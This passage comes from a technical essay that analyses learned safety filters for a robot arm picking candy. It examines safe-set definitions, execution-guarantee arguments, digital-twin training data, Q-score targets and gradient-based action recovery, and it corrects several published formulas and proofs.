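because the left side is at least zero and the right side is at most zero. A filter built on V^π can keep the robot in S_π whatever nominal policy it checks. If π respects the motors' limits, V^π is valid for them by construction, which avoids what *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the main challenge of the barrier method.

So and colleagues tested the procedure on a double integrator, which has a position, a speed and a commanded acceleration, like the gripper above the table. Two rounds produced a set that almost covered the kernel. For deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, Yang and colleagues prove that their version of the procedure never shrinks the policy's safe set and converges to K. On a robot, each round needs new runs with the filter active. Ahmed and Begum spent about two hours collecting simulated runs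 for a single Q and another 45 minutes training it.

Engineers can also enlarge S_π by retraining the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates ordinary imitation steps with steps that pull the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On an autonomous racing task, this reduced the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1%, with no filter at run time. The method requires a known set of safe actions at every training state, which nobody has for candy picking.

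A third option is to compute the safety value of a policy other than the one the filter checks, which *Safety on the Fly* (2024) calls the design policy. For avoiding a collision with the table, the design policy can be full braking, and its safe set is the gripper's whole kernel. When safety means task success, the design policy must be able to complete the task, which full braking cannot do, and the nominal policy may be the only one available that can.

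### Sets of states and actions

A set of safe states specifies where the robot may be, but not which actions keep it there. Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets*, therefore work with sets of state-action pairs. Such a set is invariant if every pair (s, a) in it leads to a state s′ that also appears in the set, paired with some action a′. They prove that the largest invariant set of pairs consists of every pair (s, a) where s is in K and a is an allowed action that keeps the robot in K.

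The gripper moves down at 0.4 m/s, and its controller holds each command for 50 milliseconds. If the gripper starts at height d and the command is an upward acceleration u, its downward speed at the end of the command is 0.4 − 0.05u and its height is d − 0.02 + 0.00125u, in metres and seconds. The gripper remains in the kernel only if this height is at least its new stopping distance, which gives the following limits.

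| Height now | Accelerations that keep the gripper in K |
|---|---|
| 4 cm | 2 m/s² only |
| 5 cm | 0.94 to 2 m/s² |
| 8.5 cm or more | all, from −2 to 2 m/s² |

A filter needs the motion law to work out these limits from the set of states, but it can look them up in the set of pairs. The candy arm has no usable motion law, and a score Q(s, a) avoids the need for one by directly defining a set of pairs as those with Q ≥ 0. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) also scores pairs, aiming to reduce the computation a filter must do during a run.

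The distinction also matters for recorded demonstrations. Cao and Borrelli assume that every recorded state is in K, but not that every recorded action keeps the robot in K. A demonstrator can make a bad move from a good state, and fitting a set only to the visited states would not detect that move.

Q takes both the state and the action as input, so it must have the right sign over a larger space than a function of the state alone. For the candy arm, that space has 157 dimensions, 149 for the state and 8 for the action. Amine and colleagues also learn a set of state-action pairs from failed runs without knowing the motion law. Their convergence proof covers linear systems without disturbances, and their numerical test uses a double integrator.

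### Why "control-invariant" is a loose name

Ahmed and Begum call the pairs with Q^π ≥ 0 the control-invariant set for the policy. If Q^π were exact, these pairs would meet Amine and colleagues' definition, because each pair leads to a state s′ in S_π, and (s′, π(s′)) also has a non-negative score. But this set is usually not the largest control-invariant set. Its states are those of S₁, so it leaves out C in the graph. Unlike the largest set, it also changes whenever engineers retrain the policy.

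Ahmed and Begum describe a positive score in two ways. In one passage it means that some sequence of actions keeps every criterion satisfied, and in another it means that π can complete the task. The move from C to D would count as safe under the first description and unsafe under the second. Their training calculation matches the second, because it uses π(s′) where the kernel calculation would use the best next action.

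A fitted score may not define an invariant set. If the network gives the policy's action in D a score of +0.1 instead of −1, the filter passes the action and the robot fails. Ahmed and Begum acknowledge this. They prefer the term "empirical safe set" and don't claim formal control invariance. According to Cao and Borrelli, a lasting guarantee would require a starting state in K, a safe action at every state the robot visits, and valid models of the motion and the constraints.

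### The execution-guarantee argument

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, claim a guarantee of task success for a related filter. Its state x is the pose of the gripper, with three numbers for position and four for orientation. The policy has an "execution guarantee" on a set of poses S if

x(t) ∈ S at all times ⇒ x(t′) ∈ X_goal at some time t′,

where X_goal contains the poses at which the task is complete. Their verbal definition is weaker. It requires only that the policy, when started in S, achieve its maximum attainable success rate, which may be well below 100%. The argument for the formula has four steps.

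1. Nothing hides the target unless it also did so in the demonstrations.
2. There is a set S, larger than the set of demonstrated poses, in which the target is visible and the policy's vision system can recognise it.
3. The arm is fully actuated, which means that commands can move the gripper in any direction. At every boundary point some command therefore moves it inward, and by Nagumo's condition a recovery controller can hold it in S.
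4. Because the policy receives familiar images throughout S, it reaches the goal.

The first two steps are plausible for a scene that does not change, but S as defined includes every pose. Ahmed and colleagues define S as the poses where the product of a visibility score and a recognisability score is at least zero. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their product is never negative. The threshold must be positive for S to have a boundary.

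The third step is correct within their model but establishes little. The command sets the gripper's velocity directly, so the arm can stop at any pose. Zero velocity satisfies Nagumo's condition on the boundary of every closed set, including a set of poses in which the camera faces the ceiling. The invariance therefore depends on the arm's ability to stand still, not on the candy or the policy.

The fourth step does not follow from the others. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the arm can follow any unobstructed path to the goal, but the guarantee requires that the policy follow one. They also write that familiar views make correct execution more likely, but this does not guarantee it.

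Their real-robot trials support this objection. A Franka arm had to drop a coloured candy into a white bin, and it succeeded in 82% to 87% of runs with the recovery controller active, compared with 50% to 70% without it. The improvement is large, but the formula implies 100%. Ahmed and colleagues say that the paths under recovery stay entirely within S. If this was also true of the failed runs, those runs contradict the formula. The weaker definition is hard to test, because the runs with recovery exceeded the success rate that was supposed to be the maximum.

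### An arm that hovers

If the policy outputs zero displacement when the gripper is 10 cm above the candy, the arm stays there forever and never reaches the goal. Learned policies can get stuck this way where the demonstrator paused. The candy is still visible and recognisable, so the arm remains in S. The first three steps of the argument hold, but its conclusion is false.

The definition of Q^π has the same gap. We can add a state E to the graph where the policy's action leads back to E. Every margin on this path is +1, so E belongs to the policy's own safe set even though the policy never finishes the task from there.

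To prove that a robot reaches its goal, one needs a quantity that guarantees progress, which neither visibility nor recognisability provides. Let W(s) be a non-negative measure of the distance still to go, and suppose that it falls by at least ε at every step until the goal. The robot then arrives from its starting state s₀ within W(s₀)/ε steps. From 10 cm away, with at least 2 mm of progress per step, that is at most 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 commands a second.

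Ahmed and Begum close the gap differently. When they compute the training targets for Q, they append a final value of +1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. An episode that ends with the arm hovering therefore has a negative target at every step. This makes the requirement a reach-avoid condition, under which the robot must reach the goal without breaking any constraint on the way. The remaining time also becomes relevant, because a gripper 10 cm above the candy may be able to finish with 100 steps left but not with 5. However, the joint and image data that Q receives do not include the time step.

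A filter can also cause hovering that would not occur with the policy alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a nominal controller that reaches its target from every starting state may no longer do so once a filter is added. The filter can create new resting points, some of which attract the robot from nearby. Consider an arm that heads straight for a bin behind a wide, flat box. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the box, and the rest slides the arm along the box to the point nearest the bin, where it stops. If the obstacle is a round post, the remaining motion carries the arm around it, unless the arm is heading exactly for the centre.

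### An object that moves

The execution-guarantee argument also fails if the candy rolls 5 cm while the arm stays still. The gripper's pose x has not changed, so x is still in S and any score that depends only on x is unchanged. Because the goal is also a set of poses, the gripper can reach the place where the candy used to be, close on nothing, and still satisfy the formula for success.

A correct state would include the position o of the candy, with a score h(x, o). At the boundary, Nagumo's condition then becomes

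∇ₓh · ẋ + ∇ₒh · ȯ ≥ 0,

where the first term is the effect of the arm's motion and the second the effect of the candy's. The filter controls ẋ but not ȯ. If the candy rolls out of view quickly enough, the second term is so negative that even the arm's top speed cannot compensate for it. Standing still no longer passes the test either, so the third step of the argument fails along with the fourth.

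Ahmed and colleagues list moving targets as an open problem and note that their framework does not explicitly model whether a grasp is feasible. Ahmed and Begum add a grasp score and include a 128-number encoding of the camera image in the state, so their Q can change when the candy rolls away even if the arm has not moved.

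## How an empirical safe set is learned

An empirical safe set has no proof of invariance, so its value depends on the data and on what the fitted function measures. Without running the policy, Ahmed and colleagues measure how visible the target would be to the camera from a given pose and how familiar the image would look. Ahmed and Begum run the policy about 500 times in a simulated copy of the workspace and use the outcomes.

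### Earlier safety critics

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error, and its failures along the way can be costly. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a second network, called a safety critic, to predict them. Engineers only have to mark failed states, such as a dropped object, with I(s) = 1 and all others with 0. The critic then estimates

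Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ],

which is the chance of a later failure, with distant failures counting for less. A high score is bad here, and the robot may choose only actions that score at most ε.

This discount can give a low score to a failure that is certain but distant. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure in 20 steps scores 0.12, the same as a 13.5% chance of failing at the next step. Both are below a limit of ε = 0.15, so both pass.

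*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of critic to divide state-action pairs into a safe set and a recovery set. When the task policy proposes an action from the recovery set, a separate policy trained to lower the critic's score takes over. The critic first learns from recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision before the robot attempts the task.

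Both groups fitted the critic to the robot's behaviour with the safeguard active. Srinivasan and colleagues' reason is that even a cautious action looks dangerous if the data come from a reckless policy, because reckless actions follow it. In the five-state graph, a critic trained with the safeguard active could accept the move from C to D, which Ahmed and Begum's Q rejects.

### A set of gripper poses

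The pose-based set starts from the gripper's poses in 40 to 45 demonstrations. For each pose, Ahmed and colleagues tilt the line from the target to the gripper by a small random angle, keeping its length, and turn the gripper slightly. They add eight more positions at the corners of a cube around the new position. They sample most densely near the target, where the view is most sensitive to the gripper's pose. A geometric check then uses limits from the demonstrations to discard candidates that are too near the target or too far from it, too close to the table, or tilted too far from vertical.

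A program renders what the wrist camera would see from each of these poses, so the arm never has to visit them. The program uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Drawing the blobs from a new viewpoint gives a realistic picture.

Each picture receives two scores. The visibility score depends on where the target appears:

FOV = exp( −[ (u − c_u)² + (v − c_v)² ] / σ² ),

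where (u, v) is the target's position in the image, (c_u, c_v) is the image centre and σ controls how fast the score falls. It is zero if the target is outside the frame or behind the camera. With σ = 200 pixels, a target 100 pixels from the centre scores 0.78, and one 300 pixels away scores 0.11. According to the paper, the score also falls when something hides the target, but the formula has no term for this.

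For the recognisability score, the policy's own image network turns the picture into a list z of 512 numbers. The program compares this list with those from the demonstration images, which have mean μ and covariance Σ. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the demonstration images vary more. The score is RECOG = exp(−D²/2). Using the policy's network makes sense because a visual change that leaves z unchanged cannot affect the policy's action through the image.

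As written, this formula would reject almost everything. The average D² over the images used to compute μ and Σ equals the number of dimensions, 512. A demonstration image at this average distance would score e⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹¹, although the paper describes familiar views as scoring near 1. A working version has to rescale the distance. Dividing D² by 512, for example, would give the same image a score of 0.61.

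The margin h is the product of the two scores. The paper's text gives a negative h to poses that fail either test, which is possible only after subtracting the positive threshold mentioned earlier, here written c:

h = FOV × RECOG − c.

With the rescaled score of 0.61, the product is 0.48 for the target 100 pixels from the centre and 0.06 for the one at 300 pixels. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first pose and drop the second. Ahmed and colleagues give no value for c, although the size of the set depends on it. Their appendix instead describes the final set as the poses that pass separate visibility, recognisability and geometric tests, which would require a threshold for each score.

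This construction has the advantage of needing no failed runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, pursue the same goal for runtime monitors, using measures of uncertainty. The drawback of the construction is that it doesn't take outcomes into account. If the policy tends to close the gripper 1 cm to the left of the candy, the poses leading up to that mistake are all still in the set, because they have a clear, familiar view of the candy.

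### Three scores for the candy arm

Ahmed and Begum keep visibility and recognisability in a modified form and add graspability. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

The visibility score is now an average over every visible point of the object, instead of being based on a single position. Each point scores 1 at the image centre and 0 at the edge. An object whose points evenly fill the image scores about 0.26, so the score tends to fall as the wrist camera approaches the candy, even if nothing is wrong.

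Recognisability is also based on a Mahalanobis distance in the policy's image features, here a set of 128 numbers. The program first reduces these to the combinations that account for 95% of the variation between demonstration images. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then converts the distance into a score. The filter presumably uses a shifted or rescaled sigmoid, because a distance is never negative and the standard logistic version would therefore give at most 0.5. Ahmed and Begum's project page describes a different reference, a prototype from the general-purpose vision network DINOv2. That score would measure whether the object looks as expected, but not whether the policy's own network represents it in a familiar way.

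The graspability score measures how closely the gripper's pose after the proposed action would match the nearest grasp in a list of good grasps. In a good grasp, the two fingers press on opposite sides of the object. These grasps are computed from the object's measured shape in the main text and taken from the demonstrations in the appendix. If the vision system loses the object completely, the score is zero.

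Only the graspability formula includes the action. The other two use the current image, so their values are the same whatever the arm does next. Graspability matters little far from the candy, so h is nearly the same there for good and bad actions. The filter has to learn the difference between them from what happens later in the run.

### Weights that follow the phase of the task

The three scores matter at different times. During the approach, the candy should be in view but no good grasp is within reach yet. Just before contact, the gripper blocks the camera, which is unavoidable. Ahmed and Begum therefore train a small network, WeightNet, to choose weights that depend on the state:

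h(s, a) = w_vis·s_vis + w_rec·s_rec + w_grasp·s_grasp − τ.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training also sets the threshold τ. The next table uses invented scores and τ = 0.6. The phase-dependent weights, in the order of the formula, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 during the approach and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 near contact.

| Phase | Visibility | Recognisability | Graspability | h, equal weights | h, phase-dependent weights |
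|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Near contact | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.07 | +0.15 |

Equal weights reject both situations, although each is normal for its phase. In Ahmed and Begum's simulations, equal weights likewise classified none of the 152 successful runs as safe, while WeightNet classified all of them as safe. But part of this difference probably comes from the threshold. The equal-weights score ranks a random successful run above a random failed one 93.5% of the time, so a lower threshold would have classified many of the successful runs as safe. The comparison has the same numbers of successful and failed runs as WeightNet's training data, which suggests that the test used the same runs, although Ahmed and Begum's project page describes the test runs as held-out.

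A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With the approach weights, a perfectly visible object in a completely unfamiliar scene, with no grasp in reach, scores 0.7, which gives a margin h of +0.1. Ahmed and Begum describe a positive h as meaning that every criterion holds, which is not true in this case. The pose-based product would be zero here.

WeightNet was trained on 270 simulated runs, each with one label for the whole run. The main text has only three scores, but the appendix mentions 12 components, some related to timing, and reports that the timing components received lower weights.

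### A simulated copy of the workspace

Finding out where the policy fails requires letting it fail, which Ahmed and Begum do in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real table. They take 100 photographs of the scene in about five minutes, and a program reconstructs it by Gaussian splatting in another fifteen. A segmentation network separates the objects so the program can move each one on its own. A kinematic model of the arm, which covers positions and angles but not forces, moves the virtual wrist camera.

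They disturb the runs in three ways:

- They move the objects by up to 5 cm and turn them by up to 30°.
- They add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05.
- They push the robot towards the boundary of the safe set by following a gradient. This requires an existing score, perhaps h or an earlier version of Q.

Data collection produces about 500 runs per task, of which about 40% fail. For each step, the program records the state, the action, the scores and the run's eventual outcome. One collection of 480 candy-task runs contains 59,779 state-action pairs, but far fewer independent examples, because all the steps in a run share one outcome. Training effectively uses a few hundred outcomes, about 200 of them failures, to fit a function with 157 inputs.

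The real robot still uses the twin. A program updates the position of each tracked object from the wrist camera ten times a second, and the policy and the three scores use the twin's rendered view. The filter therefore receives the same kind of image in training and in use, which avoids a common cause of errors in moving a network from simulation to a real robot.

### From recorded runs to training targets

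Each recorded step needs a target value that Q should reproduce. The appendix to *TAIL-Safe* computes the targets backwards from the end of the run:

y_t = min( h_t, γ·y_(t+1) ), with a final value of +1 after success and −1 after failure.

Here is the calculation for a run with four steps and γ = 0.99.

| Step | h | Target after success | Target after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.291 | −0.961 |
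| 2 | 0.4 | 0.294 | −0.970 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.980 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.300 | −0.990 |
| End | – | +1 | −1 |

The lowest margin, 0.3 at step 4, determines all the targets after a success. After a failure, the −1 overrides all four margins, even though they were positive.

Because γ is positive, γ·y_(t+1) has the same sign as y_(t+1). The minimum of two numbers is non-negative exactly when both numbers are. By induction backwards from the final step, y_t is therefore non-negative exactly when the task succeeded and no margin from step t onwards was negative.

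This exact rule gives little protection against fitting errors when the failure is far away. With γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps ahead produces a target of about −0.37. With γ = 0.95, the target is about −0.006, and an error of 0.01 could make the network's output positive. Ahmed and Begum chose 0.99 because it gives a lookahead of about 100 steps, similar to the length of their episodes. In their tests, Q separated safe from unsafe cases about equally well with either value.

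A state in a successful run can still have a negative target. If h had dipped to −0.1 at step 3 and the arm had still picked up the candy, the first three targets would be about −0.1, and those states would count as unsafe. This seems to happen often. Of the 270 runs used to test WeightNet, 152 were safe, but only 8,133 of the 26,977 states were. If every state in a safe run had counted as safe, the safe runs would have averaged 54 steps and the others 160. But in the simulated candy trials, successful filtered runs averaged 74 steps, and unfiltered runs, most of which failed, averaged 94. Many states in successful runs therefore probably had negative targets, which makes the filter intervene more than the outcomes alone would justify.

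The main text of the paper gives a different rule for the targets:

y_t = min( h_t, h_(t+1), h_(t+2), … ).

This rule has no discount and no final value, so all four targets in the example are 0.3, whether or not the arm picked up the candy. A failed run in which the scores stayed high would count as safe. The version that Ahmed and Begum published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026 contains both rules. Only the rule in the appendix matches the claim that the sign of Q predicts task success.

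### The boundary as a probability cut

The network learns by minimising the squared difference between Q and the targets. When the same state and action sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure, the best fit is the average target. Suppose the two outcomes at step 1 of the example occur with probabilities p and 1 − p. The expected squared error is

p·(Q − 0.291)² + (1 − p)·(Q + 0.961)²,

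which is smallest at

Q = 0.291·p − 0.961·(1 − p).

Q equals zero when the probability of success is p = 0.961 / (0.291 + 0.961), or about 77%. The filter would therefore pass an action that fails in 22% of cases and correct one that fails in 24%. The boundary Q = 0 is a threshold on the probability of success, so actions on either side of it can succeed or fail.

Mixed outcomes can occur even with a deterministic policy. The state may leave out something that matters, such as how slippery the candy's wrapper is or how many commands remain in the current chunk. Random noise later in a run can turn a success into a failure. A smooth network also averages over neighbouring states, some of which lead to success and others to failure. Where all similar runs end the same way, the average has the right sign and the cut does not matter.

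The 77% depends on the lowest margin in the successful runs, as the following table shows for the same failure target of −0.961.

| Target after success | Success rate at which Q = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.291 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 52% |

The filter is most tolerant of failure where the successful runs had large margins. For the candy arm, values near the second row seem realistic, because Ahmed and Begum plot two trajectories where the fitted Q is between 0.29 and 0.34 at the demonstrated actions.

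Raising the threshold makes the filter stricter. In the example, a success rate of 95% corresponds to Q ≈ 0.23, so an engineer could require at least that value. But the same threshold would reject an action that always succeeds with a lowest margin of 0.1, because its Q cannot exceed 0.1. Safety critics like those Srinivasan and colleagues trained avoid this problem because their scores do not depend on margins. Apart from the effect of the discount, their threshold directly limits the failure probability.

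The success rate that corresponds to the cut also depends on the mix of training runs. About 60% of those runs succeeded, but the unfiltered policy succeeded in 20% of the test runs, which included unusual starting positions. If successful and failed runs looked the same in both settings and only their proportions changed, the odds of success in an ambiguous state would be six times lower in the tests. At Q = 0, the chance of success would fall from 77% to about 35%. This calculation is rough, but it shows why engineers should collect training runs under conditions like those the robot will face.

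Noise can also make the targets too pessimistic. If a random disturbance at step 60 makes a run fail, the first 59 steps get negative targets too, even if the undisturbed policy would have succeeded from all of them. Srinivasan and colleagues warned of this kind of pessimism in critics trained on reckless behaviour.

### Gaps in the learned set

The twin doesn't model contact forces or friction, so it can place the gripper correctly around a candy but can't simulate a smooth wrapper slipping out between the fingers. On the real arm, Ahmed and Begum found that the twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures. They conclude that the learned set may be slightly too optimistic near contact. More runs in the same twin would not correct this error, because each would repeat it.

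The training runs also cover only displacements up to 5 cm and rotations up to 30°. Beyond that range, the image features differ from those Q was trained on, and its score can be too high or too low. An unfamiliar scene lowers the recognisability score, but Q receives the image features and joint data, not the three scores, so its value falls in a new scene only if the network happens to extrapolate that way. On the project page, Ahmed and Begum report that Q did become negative in every extreme case they staged, including a blocked camera and objects absent from the demonstrations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Q would become negative in other unfamiliar scenes.

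Objects that enter the workspace later may be harder to detect. According to the paper, the program updates the positions of tracked objects and leaves the reconstructed background unchanged. A hand that reaches over the table is neither a tracked object nor part of that background, so it might be missing from the rendered view used for the policy and the scores.

Some failures leave all three scores high. In Ahmed and Begum's second task, the robot arm must put the candy in a bowl, and the unfiltered policy sometimes tried to place it in the wrong spot or went off course after the grasp. None of the scores involves the bowl. Only the final −1 marks such a run as a failure, so Q can learn to predict the failure under the appendix's rule but not under the main text's. If the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the bowl but still delivers the candy, the run ends with +1, and the set includes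 the actions that knocked over the cup unless the collision lowered one of the scores.

Each recorded state comes with one action, usually the policy's own choice or something close to it. When the policy heads for the wrong candy, the recorded runs show that this action fails, but they rarely show what would have happened if the arm had moved left instead. To correct the action, the filter must rely on Q values for moves the robot has hardly ever tried from that state. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a second term to the training loss that makes Q highest near the actions from successful runs and lower farther away.

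## Steering the action back into the safe set

When the policy's proposed action has a negative score, the filter must find a better one before the control cycle ends. It cannot try alternatives on the arm, so it uses the fitted function Q to search for one, holding the state s fixed and varying the action a.

### Climbing the score

The gradient ∇ₐQ(s, a) contains one number for each component of the action, the rate at which Q changes with that component. Together these numbers give the direction in which Q rises fastest. Ahmed and Begum start at the policy's proposal, a₀ = π(s), and repeat the update

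aₖ₊₁ = clip( aₖ + η · ∇ₐQ(s, aₖ) / ‖∇ₐQ(s, aₖ)‖ ), with η = 0.05.

Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step 0.05 long, however steep the slope. Clipping keeps the result within the arm's limits. The search ends as soon as Q ≥ 0, or after ten steps.

Ahmed and Begum tried step lengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 worked best. They report an average of 2.3 steps per intervention. Scoring an action takes 1.2 milliseconds, computing the gradient 0.9 and the recovery step 0.7. If every step repeats all three, a full search takes 28 of the 50 milliseconds in a control cycle.

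Training rescales the gripper's movements so that the demonstrated range in each direction runs from −1 to 1. Rotations keep their original units, and the gripper command is 0 or 1. If the filter uses the same units, one step covers 2.5% of the demonstrated range of movement, and ten steps can change an action by at most 0.5. If the gripper closes for any value above 0.5, turning "close" into "open" would then use all ten steps and leave none for changing the position.

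### How far ten steps reach

Over a short step, Q rises by roughly the slope times the step length. Ahmed and Begum report a mean slope of 0.80 for their full method, so each step adds about 0.04 and ten steps add about 0.4. The table shows this calculation for four starting scores. Its second column gives how many steps before a failure the training target equals the starting score, assuming that no earlier margin was negative and γ = 0.99.

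| Score of the proposal | Steps before failure | Search steps needed | Score when the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 229 | 3 | +0.02 |
| −0.37 | 99 | 10 | +0.03 |
| −0.60 | 51 | 15 | −0.20 |
| −0.96 | 4 | 24 | −0.56 |

At this slope, the filter cannot repair a proposal that scores below −0.4. The target falls below that value about 91 steps before a failure, and the unfiltered simulated candy runs lasted 94 steps on average. In a failed run of that length, only about the first three steps had targets of −0.4 or higher. The average of 2.3 search steps suggests that most interventions began at scores much closer to zero, around −0.09 or higher. Slightly negative scores can arise when a margin briefly falls below zero, or when similar training runs ended differently.

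The slope varies, and Ahmed and Begum put its upper limit at 2.5. Ten steps at that slope would raise the score by 1.25, enough to bring almost any proposed action back into the safe set. But an action with a very low score would get there only if the slope stayed far above average throughout the search.

Partial corrections may not add up over several control cycles. If the arm executes an action whose score the search has raised from −0.96 to −0.56, the next cycle's search still starts from the policy's new proposal, which may also score −0.96.

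### The hill-shaped loss

Fitting Q to its training targets teaches the network values but not slopes. Far from the recorded actions, the fitted function may be flat or slope in an arbitrary direction. The second term in the training loss, which Ahmed and Begum weight at 0.1, should prevent this:

average of max( 0, Q(s, a) − (1 − α·‖a − a*‖) ).

Here a* is the action taken at state s in a successful run, and a is the same action with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each component. The term penalises Q wherever it rises above a cone that peaks at a* with value 1 and falls at rate α. They call the intended shape a bounded hill.

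The formula only penalizes Q for rising above the cone, so a flat function below the cone also has zero loss. Whether this penalty affects the fitted Q depends on α, which Ahmed and Begum do not report. In the two trajectories they plot, Q is about 0.3 at the demonstrated actions. Noise of up to 0.1 in each of eight components moves an action by at most 0.28. The cone drops to 0.3 within that distance only if α is about 2.5 or more. With a smaller α, the penalty would have no effect on a Q that stays near 0.3 around the demonstrated action.

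A large α has a different drawback. With α = 5, the cone reaches zero at a distance of 0.2, so the loss pushes Q below zero for actions farther away, even if they would succeed. The regression targets counteract this only where the recorded runs include such actions.

Ahmed and Begum also apply the term only to states from successful runs, to avoid creating false safe regions elsewhere. However, the filter searches mainly in states where the policy is about to fail, and there the slope depends on how the network extrapolates. In their appendix, they describe the term differently, as a penalty on flat regions where Q is negative, and report that 12% of unsafe states had flat gradients without it. The formula contains no gradient and covers no unsafe states, so any effect on flatness there would have to be indirect.

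Several actions can succeed from the same state. The policy might pass a post on the left or on the right, and each choice would have its own hill, with lower ground between them. Gradient ascent climbs the nearer hill, which is usually what an engineer would want. For policies that sample their actions, Ahmed and Begum suggest filtering the average of the samples. In this example the average leads straight into the post, so the search would start from an action the policy would hardly ever choose.

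### Spectral normalisation

A small change in the camera image should not cause a large change in the score. Ahmed and Begum limit this sensitivity with spectral normalisation, which controls how much each layer can amplify a difference between two inputs. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the method divides W by an estimate of its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

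Between the matrices, the network applies Softplus, a smooth function whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. Softplus therefore does not amplify differences either. For two inputs x and y, each consisting of a state and an action,

|Q(x) − Q(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖,

where L is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms. The smallest L for which this holds everywhere is called the Lipschitz constant of Q.

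The paper's figures for L are inconsistent as written. Ahmed and Begum normalise all four layers to a spectral norm of 1, which gives L ≤ 1, but they state a limit of 2.5 and measured 2.31. Multiplying the inputs by 2.5 before the first layer could explain the difference, because the limit in the original units would then be 2.5. Four layers with a norm of 1.26 each would also give about 2.5. The appendix compares limits from 1.5 to 3.0, so the program presumably has an adjustable factor that the description omits.

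The measurement compared Q at 10,000 random state-action pairs with Q at slightly changed copies of them. The largest ratio of the change in Q to the change in input was 2.31, so L is at least 2.31. L could still exceed 2.5, because the sample may have missed the place where Q is steepest.

With L = 2.5, an input change of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.25. Ahmed and Begum conclude that small rendering errors cannot flip an action from safe to unsafe, but this holds only for actions that score well above zero. An action that scores +0.02 can become unsafe after an input change of just over 0.008. Many corrected actions score close to zero because the search stops at the first score of zero or more.

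They also want the bound to keep the corrections from oscillating. But L limits the gradient's length, which the update discards. Steady corrections depend on how fast the gradient changes direction, which L does not limit.

### The improvement proof and its repair

Ahmed and Begum claim that each recovery step raises Q by at least η·c for some positive c, provided the gradient is not zero. Their proof rests on the inequality

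|Q(s, a + Δa) − Q(s, a) − ∇ₐQ·Δa| ≤ (L/2)·‖Δa‖².

The left side is the error from approximating Q as linear over the step Δa. This error depends on how much the gradient of Q changes over that step, so bounding the gradient is not enough.

The function Q(a) = 0.01·sin(100a), for an action with one component, is a counterexample. Its slope never exceeds 1, so L = 1. At a = 0 the slope is exactly 1, so according to the proof, a step of 0.05 should raise Q by at least 0.05 − 0.00125 = 0.04875. In fact, the step lowers Q from 0 to 0.01·sin(5), or about −0.0096.

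The repair is to use a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. Let M be a number such that

‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ(s, b)‖ ≤ M·‖a − b‖

for all actions a and b. If g is the gradient's length at the start of an unclipped step, then

Q(s, a + Δa) − Q(s, a) ≥ η·g − M·η²/2.

The right side is positive when η < 2g/M. In the sine example, M = 100 and the right side is −0.075, so the inequality no longer guarantees an increase.

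For the network that Ahmed and Begum describe, M has a usable limit. The slope of their version of Softplus changes at a rate of at most 1.25. With four matrices of norm 1 and three layers of Softplus between them, each Softplus layer contributes at most 1.25 to M, so M ≤ 3.75. At a slope of 0.80, one step then raises Q by at least

0.05 × 0.80 − 3.75 × 0.05²/2 ≈ 0.035.

If rescaled inputs explain the limit of 2.5, M grows by a factor of 2.5² to about 23, and the guaranteed increase shrinks to 0.011. The conclusion still holds for this network at the average slope. It fails on gentle slopes, because the guarantee requires g > 0.09 without rescaling and g > 0.59 with it.

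Clipping weakens the result further. If the gradient points straight out of the arm's limits, clipping cancels the step and the action does not change. Even a rise in Q at every step does not guarantee a safe action, because the search can approach a peak where Q is still negative, with the slope flattening on the way up. With M = 3.75, even if g stays at 0.80, the inequality guarantees success within ten steps only if the starting score is about −0.35 or higher.

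### What the recovery tests measured

Ahmed and Begum tested the search from 200 unsafe starting states, using three versions of Q.

| Training of Q | Mean slope | States recovered | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.036 | 20% | 170 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.041 | 35% | 67 |
| Spectral normalisation and hill-shaped loss | 0.80 | 100% | 2 |

The test let the search move much farther than the filter can on the robot. The search could take up to 200 steps of 0.2, a total distance of 40, while the robot's filter can take ten steps, a total of 0.5. Recoveries in the last row took two steps on average, a distance of 0.4, which the robot's filter can cover in eight of its shorter steps. But the filter could not recover from a state that needed four of the longer steps, and such states may exist even though the average was two.

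The hill-shaped loss made a large difference to the search but barely affected classification. On the project page, Ahmed and Begum report that Q ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 98.4% of the time without the loss and 99.3% with it. A score can therefore detect failures very well and still be nearly useless for steering.

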